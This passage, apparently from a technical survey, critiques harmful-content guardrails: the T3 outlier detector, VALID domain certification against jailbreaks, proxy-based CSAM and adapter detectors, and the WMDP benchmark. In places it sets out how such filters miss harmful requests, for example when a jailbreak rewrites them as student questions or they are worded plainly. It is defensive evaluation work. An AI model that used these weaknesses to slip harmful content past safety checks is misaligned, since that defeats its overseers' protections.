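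T3 starts with three text encoders, which are programs that turn a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It compares each new prompt with m safe reference prompts and with the other prompts in the same test batch, which has n prompts in total. Around each reference prompt it draws a ball just large enough to reach the k-th nearest reference prompt. Around the new prompt it draws another ball, which reaches the k-th nearest prompt in the test batch. T3 then calculates four measures:

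- precision, which is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball and 0 otherwise;
- density, the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km;
- recall, the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball;
- coverage, which is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

With three encoders, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits a density model, either a Gaussian mixture or the one-class support vector machine described earlier, to the numbers for safe prompts. It then flags new prompts that score as improbable. The reference set for most tests has about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and questions, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

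### Benchmark results

Ganguly and colleagues report the following "false positive rates at 95% detection" for six collections of toxic or hateful text, where lower is better. The T3 results are for its support-vector version. DuoGuard and PolyGuard are guardrail models trained on harmful examples, and Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer.

| Benchmark | T3 | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
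|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |

The T3 paper compares T3's 2.0% and 3.5% with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", but those are DuoGuard's figures, and Perspective API did better on both. T3's error is about 26 times lower than Perspective API's on OffensEval and three times lower on Davidson, but slightly higher on Civil Comments. Several other guardrails have 100% error throughout, largely because they return a verdict instead of a graded score, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

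The label on these figures is probably wrong as well. The paper defines them as the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. But in one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported figure is 4.35%, which matches two out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. On OffensEval, T3 would then miss 2% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts.

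A developer can set this kind of threshold using only benign data, but a busy service could hardly accept false alarms on one benign prompt in 20.

T3 does much worse on direct requests for harmful help. Its apparent miss rate is 16% to 17% on AdvBench, depending on the density model, but 59% to 67% on HarmBench, 59% to 68% on MaliciousInstruct and 78% to 88% on BeaverTails. Most of the other detectors also do badly on these.

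Comparisons with conventional guardrails are further complicated because text foreign to one detector may be familiar to another. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and Laidlaw (2026) observe that failures truly foreign to off-the-shelf models are hard to find, since these models have trained on vast safety datasets. They therefore supply a restricted training set and train their own monitors on it, a control that T3's comparisons lack.

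### Harm or house style?

In nearly all of these tests, the safe prompts come from one group of datasets and the harmful prompts from another. OffensEval, HatEval and Davidson consist of social media posts, while T3's reference prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector that flagged every social media post would do very well on all three, and these are the benchmarks where T3 has its lowest error. OffensEval also contains inoffensive posts, so researchers could measure how often T3 flags them.

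The results on specialised subjects have the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a detector to general-purpose prompts and report an AUROC of 0.996 for policy violations involving computer code and 0.998 for violations in human resources. They conclude that harmful content leaves a consistent geometric signature, but the detector may have picked up the subject, because the safe prompts in the comparison are again the general ones, not innocent questions about code or hiring. Their discussion shows that a difference in subject is easy to detect, since nearly every method they tried is close to perfect when the safe set consists of mathematics problems and the foreign set of philosophy, literature or cooking.

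On a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stays between 0.977 and 0.982, whereas DuoGuard's ranges from 0.83 to 0.99. However, the paper reports no separate set of safe prompts for each language, so a detector that flagged everything in Polish would get an excellent score for Polish. T3 also scores 0.980 in English, so flagging text because it is in a foreign language cannot fully explain the results, but these figures don't show how often T3 would flag a harmless Polish question.

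Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the source of a dataset can inflate scores like these. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including Dolly and AdvBench. Some datasets were wholly malicious and others wholly benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, and standard remedies such as adversarial training and reweighting did not close the gap.

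Fomin did not test T3, and the result applies to it only in part. T3 never trains on a harmful dataset, so it cannot learn that dataset's quirks. But in its evaluation, any departure from the safe datasets counts as a success, and Fomin's dataset classifier shows that sources differ enough for a detector to separate them without detecting harm. Still, 0.912 is well above chance, so Fomin's classifiers had also learned something about attacks that applied to new datasets, and T3 may have as well.

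Two of T3's tests take both safe and harmful text from the same source, and they give conflicting results. The first uses Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried scored about 0.5, which is chance. They argue that the test is unfair because the chosen responses include lists of profanities and are nearly identical in meaning to the rejected ones. Their objection to the labels is reasonable, and chance performance on this test is little evidence of how well the methods detect clear-cut harm.

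The other test combines OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, with a set of toxic prompts. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93, with an apparent miss rate of 22% to 25%. This is the best evidence that it can detect more than where a prompt came from. But for this test the researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts instead of their general collection. DuoGuard had an almost identical AUROC without that advantage, although it missed more toxic prompts at the chosen threshold. One version of LlamaGuard missed only 15%.

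Ganguly and colleagues reply that T3 works when its safe data accurately represent safe use, and that every other safety method also depends on its training distribution. They suggest combining T3 with a slower method that reasons about intent in borderline cases. That method would need some account of what is forbidden, which T3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two hard requests

A detector of unusual text may well pass harmful requests and block harmless ones. For example, it might pass a request for a classified detail of weapon design because the request is one polite sentence that reads like a physics homework question. It might also block someone who asks when their next dose of medicine is due, because the label they pasted in is half in Polish and full of scanning errors.

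T3's results on plainly worded requests support the worry about the homework question. On XSTest, a set of short, simple questions, T3's AUROC is 0.68 with one density model and 0.58 with the other, while DuoGuard's is 0.84. At the 5% threshold, T3 apparently misses more than 80% of the harmful questions.

T3 did better against HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as questions from a curious student. After fitting to 1,250 prompts from Dolly, it caught all but two of 46 such prompts. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts still express harmful intent in atypical ways. They may be right, but all 46 came from one rewriting procedure and the safe prompts came from elsewhere, so T3 could have been detecting the rewriting rather than the harmful intent. Testing it on harmless questions rewritten by the same procedure would help to distinguish the two explanations.

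The published tests offer little evidence either way about the medicine label. WildGuardMix, another collection on which T3 did fairly well, marks each prompt as harmful or not and as adversarially worded or not. The researchers counted a prompt as harmful if either mark applied, so T3 was scored as correct when it flagged an innocent but adversarially worded request. OR-Bench does contain innocent requests that look suspicious, but T3 had trained on thousands of similar ones. A developer could do the same for any kind of odd request it foresees, though the guardrail would then also accept harmful requests that resemble them.

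### One harmful prompt among many benign ones

Much of T3's accuracy comes from recall and coverage, two measures that depend on the other prompts in the test batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, the error at their 95% setting rose from 1–2% to 20–35% on four benchmarks. A plain nearest-neighbour detector still did worse, with errors above 80% on toxic text.

A harmful prompt looks much more normal when it arrives alone among benign prompts than in a batch with many harmful ones, because the ball around it must reach its nearest neighbours in the batch. If many of the other prompts are harmful, those neighbours are close, so the ball is small and probably contains no safe reference prompts. If the others are all benign, the ball must extend into the region that benign prompts occupy.

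The paper's own formula for large samples gives an idea of the effect. At a given point, the chance that a prompt's ball contains a safe reference prompt is about

1 − exp(−λ · k · r),

where λ is the number of reference prompts per test prompt and r is the density of safe prompts at that point divided by the density of the whole test batch. Take λ = 1 and k = 5, and a harmful prompt at a point where harmful prompts are 100 times as dense as safe ones. If a share π of the batch is harmful, r is 1 / (1 − π + 100π).

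| Harmful share of the batch | Chance that the ball contains a safe prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

The chance is about 99% for an ordinary benign prompt. Coverage therefore separates harmful from benign prompts very well in the first two rows but hardly at all in the last, and recall weakens in the same way.

In their conference slides, Ganguly and colleagues describe computing the measures on a mixture of safe and foreign text. But benchmark mixtures can contain a lot of harmful text. One with 10,000 harmful and 15,000 safe prompts would be in the second row of the table, whereas real traffic may be closer to the last. They also built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, where it checks partly written answers in batches of 32. They report that this slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but give no detection rates for this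 live setting.

Dependence on the batch can also cause false alarms. If a class of students sends nearly the same harmless question, each copy has many close neighbours and therefore a tiny ball, so it may look foreign. An operator could avoid both problems by comparing each prompt with a fixed pool of benign prompts, but then the published error rates would not apply.

### What else went into the detector

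Ganguly and colleagues chose ν, the strictness setting of the one-class model, from five values between 0.01 and 0.5 by "validation accuracy", but they do not describe the validation data. Accuracy on safe prompts alone would tend to favour the loosest boundary, while including harmful or artificial outliers would have given T3 some outside information about what to flag. The researchers state that they fitted the density models without test data or harmful labels and did not tune thresholds for each benchmark.

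The training text may also have contained some harmful material. The paper's main text lists three sources of safe prompts, but the appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, and the researchers criticise the "safe" half of that dataset for its profanity. A few offensive passages would not invalidate the results on toxicity, and might have made T3's task harder. For a prohibited harm, though, a developer would have to check such a collection much more carefully.

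The choice of encoder also has a large effect. T3's error on OffensEval rose from 2% to 41% with a four-billion-parameter encoder and to 40% with an eight-billion-parameter one. The researchers present these tests as proof that T3 keeps its lead over similar detectors, and it does. But if harm left a consistent signature in the meaning of a text, one would not expect a larger encoder to make it so much harder to detect.

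### Domain certification

Many deployed chatbots are built for a single task, and their operators rely mostly on instructions to keep them to it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, 2026) concludes that models urgently need better ways to stay within their purpose, and that improved prompting is a promising first step. But prompting cannot guarantee that a model will stay on task when a determined user tries to divert it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide such a guarantee.

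VALID uses two language models. The main model L is large and capable, and writes an answer y to the user's prompt x. The guide G is a much smaller model that the developer trains from scratch on permitted text only. For a medical chatbot, this text would be medical questions and answers. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to the answer without ever receiving the prompt.

VALID accepts an answer of N tokens (words or pieces of words) only if

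log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where L(y|x) is the probability that the main model gives that answer to that prompt, and k is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the main model finds the answer far more likely than the guide does, VALID discards it and the main model tries again. After T failed attempts the system declines to answer.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a main model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. On a permitted answer, the guide gives each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2 per token, or 1 in base-2 logarithms. On an off-topic answer, the guide gives each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10 per token, or about 3.3 in base-2 logarithms. A threshold of k = 2 would accept the first answer and reject the second at any length. The threshold includes N because long permitted answers would otherwise eventually fail.

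The guarantee follows in a few steps. For the system to output y on a particular attempt, the main model must write y, which has probability L(y|x), and VALID must accept it. If the answer fails the test, the probability of output is zero. If it passes, rearranging the test gives

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

So in both cases the probability on one attempt is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, and the probability that at least one of them outputs y cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Writing M for the whole system,

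M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. In the example, a 20-token off-topic answer with k = 2 and T = 1 has a limit of (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

Jailbreaks normally try to make the main model as likely as possible to give the forbidden answer, but here that increases the ratio and triggers a rejection. To get the answer accepted, an attacker must find a prompt that makes that answer improbable, then hope the main model writes it anyway.

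### How tight the bound is in practice

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. Their guides had 34 million to 184 million parameters, while the main models had two to eight billion. With the threshold set to reject 10% of permitted text, 95% of the off-topic samples in all three settings had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

Requiring a given limit to hold for every off-topic answer in the test set makes VALID reject some proper answers. For the medical chatbot, a limit of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of them. The main model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. When correct answers counted only if VALID accepted them, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejections at some thresholds while raising the limit only fivefold.

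The guide had trained on PubMedQA's training questions. On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the certified score was only 37.1% even with a limit of 1 on the worst off-topic answer, which doesn't restrict that answer. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 14.1%. The researchers attribute this to a difference between the two kinds of question and expect that training the guide on questions like MMLU's would help. So the guide, like T3, responds partly to the form of a text. For a real medical chatbot, the guide would have to be trained on text written the way patients write as well as on journal text.

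They took more care than the T3 researchers to separate subject from form. They removed peculiar formatting from the news articles and the Shakespeare text because a model could use it as a shortcut. When they matched the medical and off-topic answers for length, the gap between the two groups widened. The bound holds whatever the reason for the guide's low probability. Even if the guide gives an answer a tiny probability because of its punctuation, the system is still provably unlikely to produce that exact answer.

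### What the bound leaves out

The limit applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but a forbidden answer can be worded in many ways. If 40 places in an answer each allow two equally good words, there are about a trillion versions. Limits of 10⁻¹⁰ on each would add up to more than 100, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the sum over all forbidden answers, so they report the worst case in a finite test set. They suggest that an operator that handles ten requests a second and tolerates one off-topic answer a year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. The calculation is sound for any single wording, but it does not give the yearly risk of receiving the forbidden information in some form.

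A complete guarantee would require adding up the bound over all forbidden answers of N tokens, which gives T · 2^(kN) times the combined probability that the guide assigns to those answers. With k = 2 and N = 40, 2^(kN) is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. For the total to be a useful bound, the guide's combined probability would have to be below one in 10²⁴, which is too small to verify by sampling from the guide.

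Certifying a model against a set of forbidden answers requires a test set of those answers, which poses a particular difficulty for prohibited harms. Emde and colleagues used film reviews, Bible passages and general trivia. However, an organisation that lawfully holds a harmful text can use the formula to calculate the limit for that text from the guide's probability and the settings k and T, without making the main model produce anything.

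The guide ignores the prompt, so it cannot assess an answer in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns. The chatbot could give the same answer to someone asking how often to shower. They recommend training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, which gives the guide some of the missing context. A small guide may also be unable to distinguish a true medical statement from its opposite. The guarantee covers only whether an answer is on topic, so harmful answers within the topic can pass.

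### Which products are narrow enough

A bank's customer-service chatbot or a tax helper is a good candidate for a guardrail trained on benign text. Its permitted text is limited and easy to collect, and sexual material about children or instructions for building a weapon would be very unlike anything in it. Both often run on general models that could produce far more than the job requires.

A supermarket's meal planner is harder to guard. Emde and colleagues mention one that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A guide trained on recipes would probably assign the ingredients a low likelihood, but the rest of the text would look like any other recipe, and the test averages over the whole answer, so the recipe could still pass. A chemistry tutor or an assistant for virologists would be even harder to guard, because the permitted text shares subjects and vocabulary with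 the dangerous knowledge.

For a general-purpose assistant, the permitted domain includes nearly everything people lawfully write. A guide trained on all of it would give reasonable probabilities to almost any fluent text, including forbidden answers assembled from lawful pieces, so the threshold could no longer separate forbidden answers from permitted ones. Like other guardrails, VALID also offers no protection once someone has downloaded the main model.

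## Proxy concepts and when they transfer

A developer defending a general-purpose model needs some information about the harm itself. One way to get it is to use a proxy concept, which is a lawful stand-in for the harm. A defence transfers if it works about as well on the real harm as on the proxy.

### Four kinds of proxy

A component is one part of the harm that is lawful by itself. CSAM combines a minor with sexual content, so a developer can train one detector on ordinary photographs of children and another on adult pornography. An analogue has the same structure as the harm but different content. For example, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev et al., 2025) uses "child wearing glasses" because it also combines a child with a second concept.

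A precursor is background knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, such as general virology used in place of weapon instructions. A milder neighbour is a less serious, lawful version of the harm. Adult pornography is a component when a developer pairs it with an age estimator, and a milder neighbour when the developer trains a single detector on it and hopes the detector will also catch CSAM.

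| Proxy | What it can train | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A detector for one part of the harm | Errors on that part, in lawful images |
| Analogue | A trial version of a defence, but nothing that recognises the harm | Whether a method can work on concepts with this structure |
| Precursor | Filters and refusals for the surrounding subject | Whether a model has the background knowledge |
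| Milder neighbour | A detector that may also respond to worse material | How performance changes as content becomes more severe |

### A bound on transfer

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after a change of data. Let S be the distribution of proxy data and T the target distribution, meaning the inputs that the defence will meet in use. For every classifier h in a family H,

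ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of inputs that h gets wrong on S and on T. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap between those two disagreement rates over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

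1. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h* plus the rate of disagreement.
2. The rate of disagreement on T is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on S.
3. On S, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives the bound.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with benign inputs centred on 0 and real harmful ones on 2, shows how large the terms can be. Suppose the developer has only a proxy centred on 4, and that benign and harmful inputs are equally common. The best cutoff for the proxy is 2, which gives an error of 2.3%, the only error the developer would see. On the real harm, the same cutoff misses half of all harmful inputs, and the overall error is 26%. For the family of simple cutoffs, ½ d is 34% and λ is 22%, and adding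 these to the 2.3% gives a bound of 58%. The real error is within that bound, but random guessing would have an error of only 50%.

In ordinary applications, developers can estimate the missing terms. A company that moves a speech recogniser to a new accent can collect recordings of that accent and estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell them from the old recordings. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is probably small. The company can also estimate λ by transcribing some of the new recordings.

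A developer worried about CSAM cannot estimate the distance or λ. Estimating the distance requires real harmful images, though they need not be labelled, and estimating λ requires labelled ones. Benign traffic supplies only the lawful part of T. More proxy data will improve the estimate of ε_S(h) but leave the distance and λ unknown.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the uncertainty about whether a detector will transfer. A developer can train on one lawful dataset and test on another to learn how fragile the detector is in general. It can also order lawful test cases by their similarity to the harm and check whether performance falls as the cases get closer to it. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold the material can run the detector and return only the error rates. Police or hotline tests of past detectors show how far performance has dropped between lawful test data and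 the real material. None of these guarantees that a new detector will work, although a direct test by an authorised organisation comes closest.

### Detecting CSAM from its components

Researchers have combined age estimation with pornography detection for years, mainly to help police search seized devices. *Data-efficient deep learning* (Kumar, 2022), a thesis from the University of León in Spain, explains that splitting the problem into adult content and age group makes each part simpler and allows researchers to assemble very large lawful datasets. Kumar built a dataset of two million pornographic images and another of 80,000 faces labelled by apparent age.

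A typical system gives each image a score for sexual content, finds the faces and estimates their ages. It flags the image only if the score is above a threshold and at least one face appears to belong to a minor.

Requiring both detectors to agree can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose the age estimator wrongly detects a minor in 5% of benign images, and the sexual-content classifier wrongly detects sexual content in 2%. If the errors are independent, the combination flags only 0.1% of benign images. If the age estimator also errs on every image the classifier gets wrong, the combination flags 2%. On a website for adult pornography, nearly every image contains sexual content, so the classifier would rule out very few images and the false positive rate would be close to the age estimator's 5%.

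The cost is that the system misses a harmful image if either detector misses it. With recalls (the share of relevant images that a detector finds) of 0.95 and 0.90 and independent errors, the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. In 100 harmful images, one detector misses five and the other misses ten. If they miss entirely different images, the system loses 15 and its recall is 85%. If the five are all among the ten, it loses only ten and its recall is 90%. Correlation matters more when the detectors are weaker:

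| Recall of the two detectors | No shared misses | Independent errors | Misses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 85% | 85.5% | 90% |
| 80% and 70% | 50% | 56% | 70% |

So if each detector's recall is fixed, errors that occur together increase the combined recall here. But such errors usually have a common cause, which may be more frequent in real material. For example, a fifth of real images might be too dark or blurred for either detector to work well, with recalls of 50% and 40% on those images and still 95% and 90% on the rest. The combined recall is then 0.8 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.20, or about 72%. This is well below the 85% minimum suggested by the lawful tests, because the detectors' average recalls have fallen to 86% and 80%.

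### Tests on police images

The clearest published test of a component system is a Brazilian thesis, *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces* (Macedo Neto, 2019), which combined a face detector, an age estimator and a pornography classifier released by Yahoo. The Brazilian Federal Police gathered and labelled 2,138 test images, 836 of which counted as CSAM.

| Task on the police images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
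|---|---|---|---|
| Finding children | 82.55% | 90.80% | 72.30% |
| Finding nudity or sex | 85.78% | 80.99% | 95.17% |
| Finding CSAM | 79.84% | 80.73% | 63.64% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The system found about 532 of the 836 images and missed 304. On Adience, a lawful collection of faces, the age estimator had separated children from adults with 94.1% accuracy. The 82.55% on police images is closer to what an investigator would experience, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the system also had to find the faces in the police images.

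Correlation between the two components' errors cannot explain how low the combined recall is. If the components had recalls of 72.30% and 95.17% on the same images, the combined recall would be at least 67.5%, even if they never missed the same image. The component recalls must therefore come from different images than the combined recall. The published accuracy for finding children is possible only if the test covered the 1,065 images that show a child's face. Of the 836 CSAM images, 172 show no child's face, so a system that depends on faces will usually miss them. A developer with only lawful portraits would not have known how common such images are.

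Macedo Neto's system still compared well with two tools police already used. One relied on skin colour and found 83% of the CSAM, but more than half of its flags were wrong. The other searched for known files and found 59%. The results are weak evidence about older teenagers, because Macedo Neto counted the age groups up to 13 as children and the group from 15 to 20 as adults. A detector for the legal category has to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning* (2019) attributes inaccurate age estimates for minors to a lack of datasets with adequate age labels.

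Other groups have also tested on real material. Kumar used a million adult pornographic images, a million non-pornographic ones and 5,000 real abuse images from police forces, and the combined system did better than earlier methods. GVIS, the research group at León, lists a 2017 comparison of pornography detectors that also used material from the Spanish police. In *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography* (2018), Vitorino and colleagues trained networks on lawful tasks, then fine-tuned them on data from the real problem. Their system is therefore evidence that proxies are a good starting point, but not that they are enough.

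Some evaluations don't test on the harm itself. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) used 6,000 images from a database of adult pornography and ordinary scenes, and mostly measured speed on different computers. The classifier's recall was 74%. Macedo Neto used the same Yahoo model and found 95% of the nude or sexual police images, though at a deliberately low threshold and with plain nudity included. A test on lawful images can therefore underestimate how well a classifier detects the illegal ones, as well as overestimate it.

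Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026) built a newer system with the same three parts, described in *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial*. The system treats any face with an estimated age under 20 as a possible minor, to allow for errors of a few years. The researchers had no real CSAM, so they could evaluate only false positives and processing time, and they say the system needs validation on police data before anyone relies on it. To save time, the system clears every image in which it finds no face. The researchers acknowledge the danger and suggest sending such images to a person instead. This shortcut would look like an improvement in a test of false positives, but the Brazilian police images suggest it could be a serious mistake.

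### Adult pornography as a milder neighbour

Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, were able to measure how well adult pornography substitutes for child sexual abuse material. They worked with the Polish hotline Dyżurnet, whose analysts had labelled images from public reports. The researchers sent their programs to an isolated server and received only aggregate results. Their classifier, one component of a planned system, was meant to separate sexually explicit images from all others, regardless of the age of the people in them.

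A classifier trained on the hotline's own images reached 89.57% accuracy on held-out ones. When it was trained only on lawful images, namely adult pornography and ordinary photographs, its accuracy on the hotline images fell to 70.99%. About 64% of the hotline images were sexually explicit, so a program that labelled every image explicit would have scored only seven percentage points lower.

This problem did not show up in tests on lawful data. On the adult pornography test set, the classifier trained without hotline images scored 79.41%, higher than the 74.47% scored by the one trained with them.

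Gutfeter and colleagues' explanations correspond to both unknown terms in the transfer bound. The images differed because much of the adult pornography consisted of video frames, with many close-ups and near-duplicates, which increases the distance d. The labels also followed different rules, since many frames from pornographic videos were not explicit by the hotline's definition. A single classifier cannot satisfy two conflicting definitions, which increases λ. The researchers used extra annotations to remove frames that did not fit, but accuracy was still low.

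The hotline's neutral images were also unusually difficult to classify. Of the 2,770 in the main test set, 1,206 contained nudity or mild erotica. Accuracy might therefore be higher on ordinary web traffic, but a hotline needs to distinguish these cases. A simple detector of private body parts could not replace the classifier, because more than 9% of neutral images showed such body parts and about 12% of images of sexual activity did not.

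Adding adult pornography to the hotline training data had almost no effect on accuracy on the hotline's images. A model trained first on weakly labelled hotline images, pornography and ordinary photographs, then on the main hotline set, reached 90.17% accuracy. The same training without pornography gave 90.18%. These results suggest that ordinary photographs and more hotline data were useful additions.

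### Detecting synthetic images as content becomes more severe

Testing on a milder, related concept can also show whether performance changes as material becomes more extreme. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) ran such a test on synthetic-image detectors, which estimate whether AI produced an image. People rated 1,500 generated images for sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate speech and stereotypes, and the researchers assigned each image its most severe rating.

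They compared detectors trained on benign images with versions of the same detectors that had also trained on synthetic images collected from social media. The figures are average scores for the likelihood that an image is synthetic:

| Detector | Safe images | Extreme images |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI, benign training | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| SPAI, broader training | 81.4% | 97.3% |
| RINE, benign training | 57.5% | 48.9% |
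| RINE, broader training | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| NPR, benign training | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| NPR, broader training | 60.0% | 73.1% |

All three detectors trained on benign images became less confident on extreme images, while the three broader versions became more confident. A fourth detector, DeFake, fell from 77.9% to 67.0%. In principle, whether a machine made an image should not depend on the image's subject, so a developer might have expected training on benign images to be enough.

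Detectors' scores probably do depend on subject matter, but the comparison used only synthetic images. A detector that had simply learned to associate explicit content with AI would also score well on them, and would then mislabel real explicit photographs. The mix of image generators may also have differed between the safe and extreme groups, since some generators produced harmful images more readily than others. The severity ratings combine violence with sexual content, so the results don't show how large the fall would be for CSAM. The fall is still a reason to doubt that a detector's score on benign synthetic images will hold for abusive ones.

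### Screening adapters without producing images

An adapter is a small file that specialises a downloaded image model in a particular subject or style. Offenders exchange adapters that specialise models in CSAM, and platforms that host adapters cannot lawfully check one by generating images with it. Two recent methods examine the adapter itself and use proxies in different ways.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, feed random noise into a model with the adapter attached and record the model's internal activity, without producing an image. They call this Gaussian probing. They developed it on about 2,000 adapters, half trained on ordinary images and half on lawful adult pornography. Authorised organisations then gave them access to real CSAM adapters for three image models (18, 34 and 74 adapters).

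The method identified all the real CSAM adapters. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters for two of the image models and 4.2% for the third. With samples this small, finding 18 out of 18 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. The researchers also divided the real CSAM adapters into five groups and tested on each in turn, so the final classifier had trained on real CSAM adapters from the other groups. The lawful adult content helped them choose a method, but they did not train the final classifier on it alone.

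Scores on lawful datasets could easily have led Suriyakumar and colleagues to choose the wrong method. On lawful datasets left out of training, a rival method that used the adapters' raw weights did better than Gaussian probing for two of the three image models. On real CSAM adapters it did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers had preferred probing because further tests showed that the raw weights partly revealed which dataset an adapter was trained on. Understanding why a detector succeeded on the proxy was a better guide than its score, although the small number of real adapters may also have put the rival at a disadvantage.

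*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) uses apparent age as a component proxy. Using only linear algebra, its method extracts the main direction in which an adapter changes each relevant part of the model. A classifier distinguished between adapters trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993. It made no confident age predictions for 627 adapters on unrelated subjects such as birds and landscapes.

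The benign-only approach was also tested on the same features. A detector of unusual adapters picked out textures with an AUROC of 0.96, but its AUROC for age was 0.49, no better than chance, so detecting age required some supervision on age.

Africa and colleagues then created a graded series of 270 adapters, with between 10% and 90% children's faces in the training images. The classifier had not been trained on mixtures, but its estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of children's faces, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match in order). This is good evidence that the classifier responds to age in general and not just to the two extremes. However, the series varies only the subjects' age and contains no sexual content. An adapter that combines the two concepts might change the model in a direction that neither concept alone would reveal. The researchers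 acknowledge that success on benign proxies does not guarantee that the method will generalise to CSAM adapters.

### Precursors and the WMDP benchmark

The usual proxy for dangerous weapons knowledge is knowledge that leads up to it. The best-known collection of such proxies is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They removed sensitive information before releasing the set. They intended that a model with the hazardous knowledge would also do well on the questions, while a person who read them would learn nothing that made an attack much easier.

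*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the biology portion as expert-written, four-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Topics include virology with both peaceful and harmful uses, genetic techniques and viral vectors. The benchmark also comes with 24,453 biology documents for training defences, which O'Brien and colleagues used to help build a filter for a model's training data. A precursor can therefore support both training and testing without anyone writing down the dangerous knowledge itself.

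The main objection is that a WMDP score may not track a model's ability to help with a weapon, partly because the questions are multiple-choice. Random guessing gives 25%, and a model that could always rule out two of the four options would average 50% without knowing any of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce such shortcuts with a subset of more robust questions and another subset in which the model completes a statement without a list of options.

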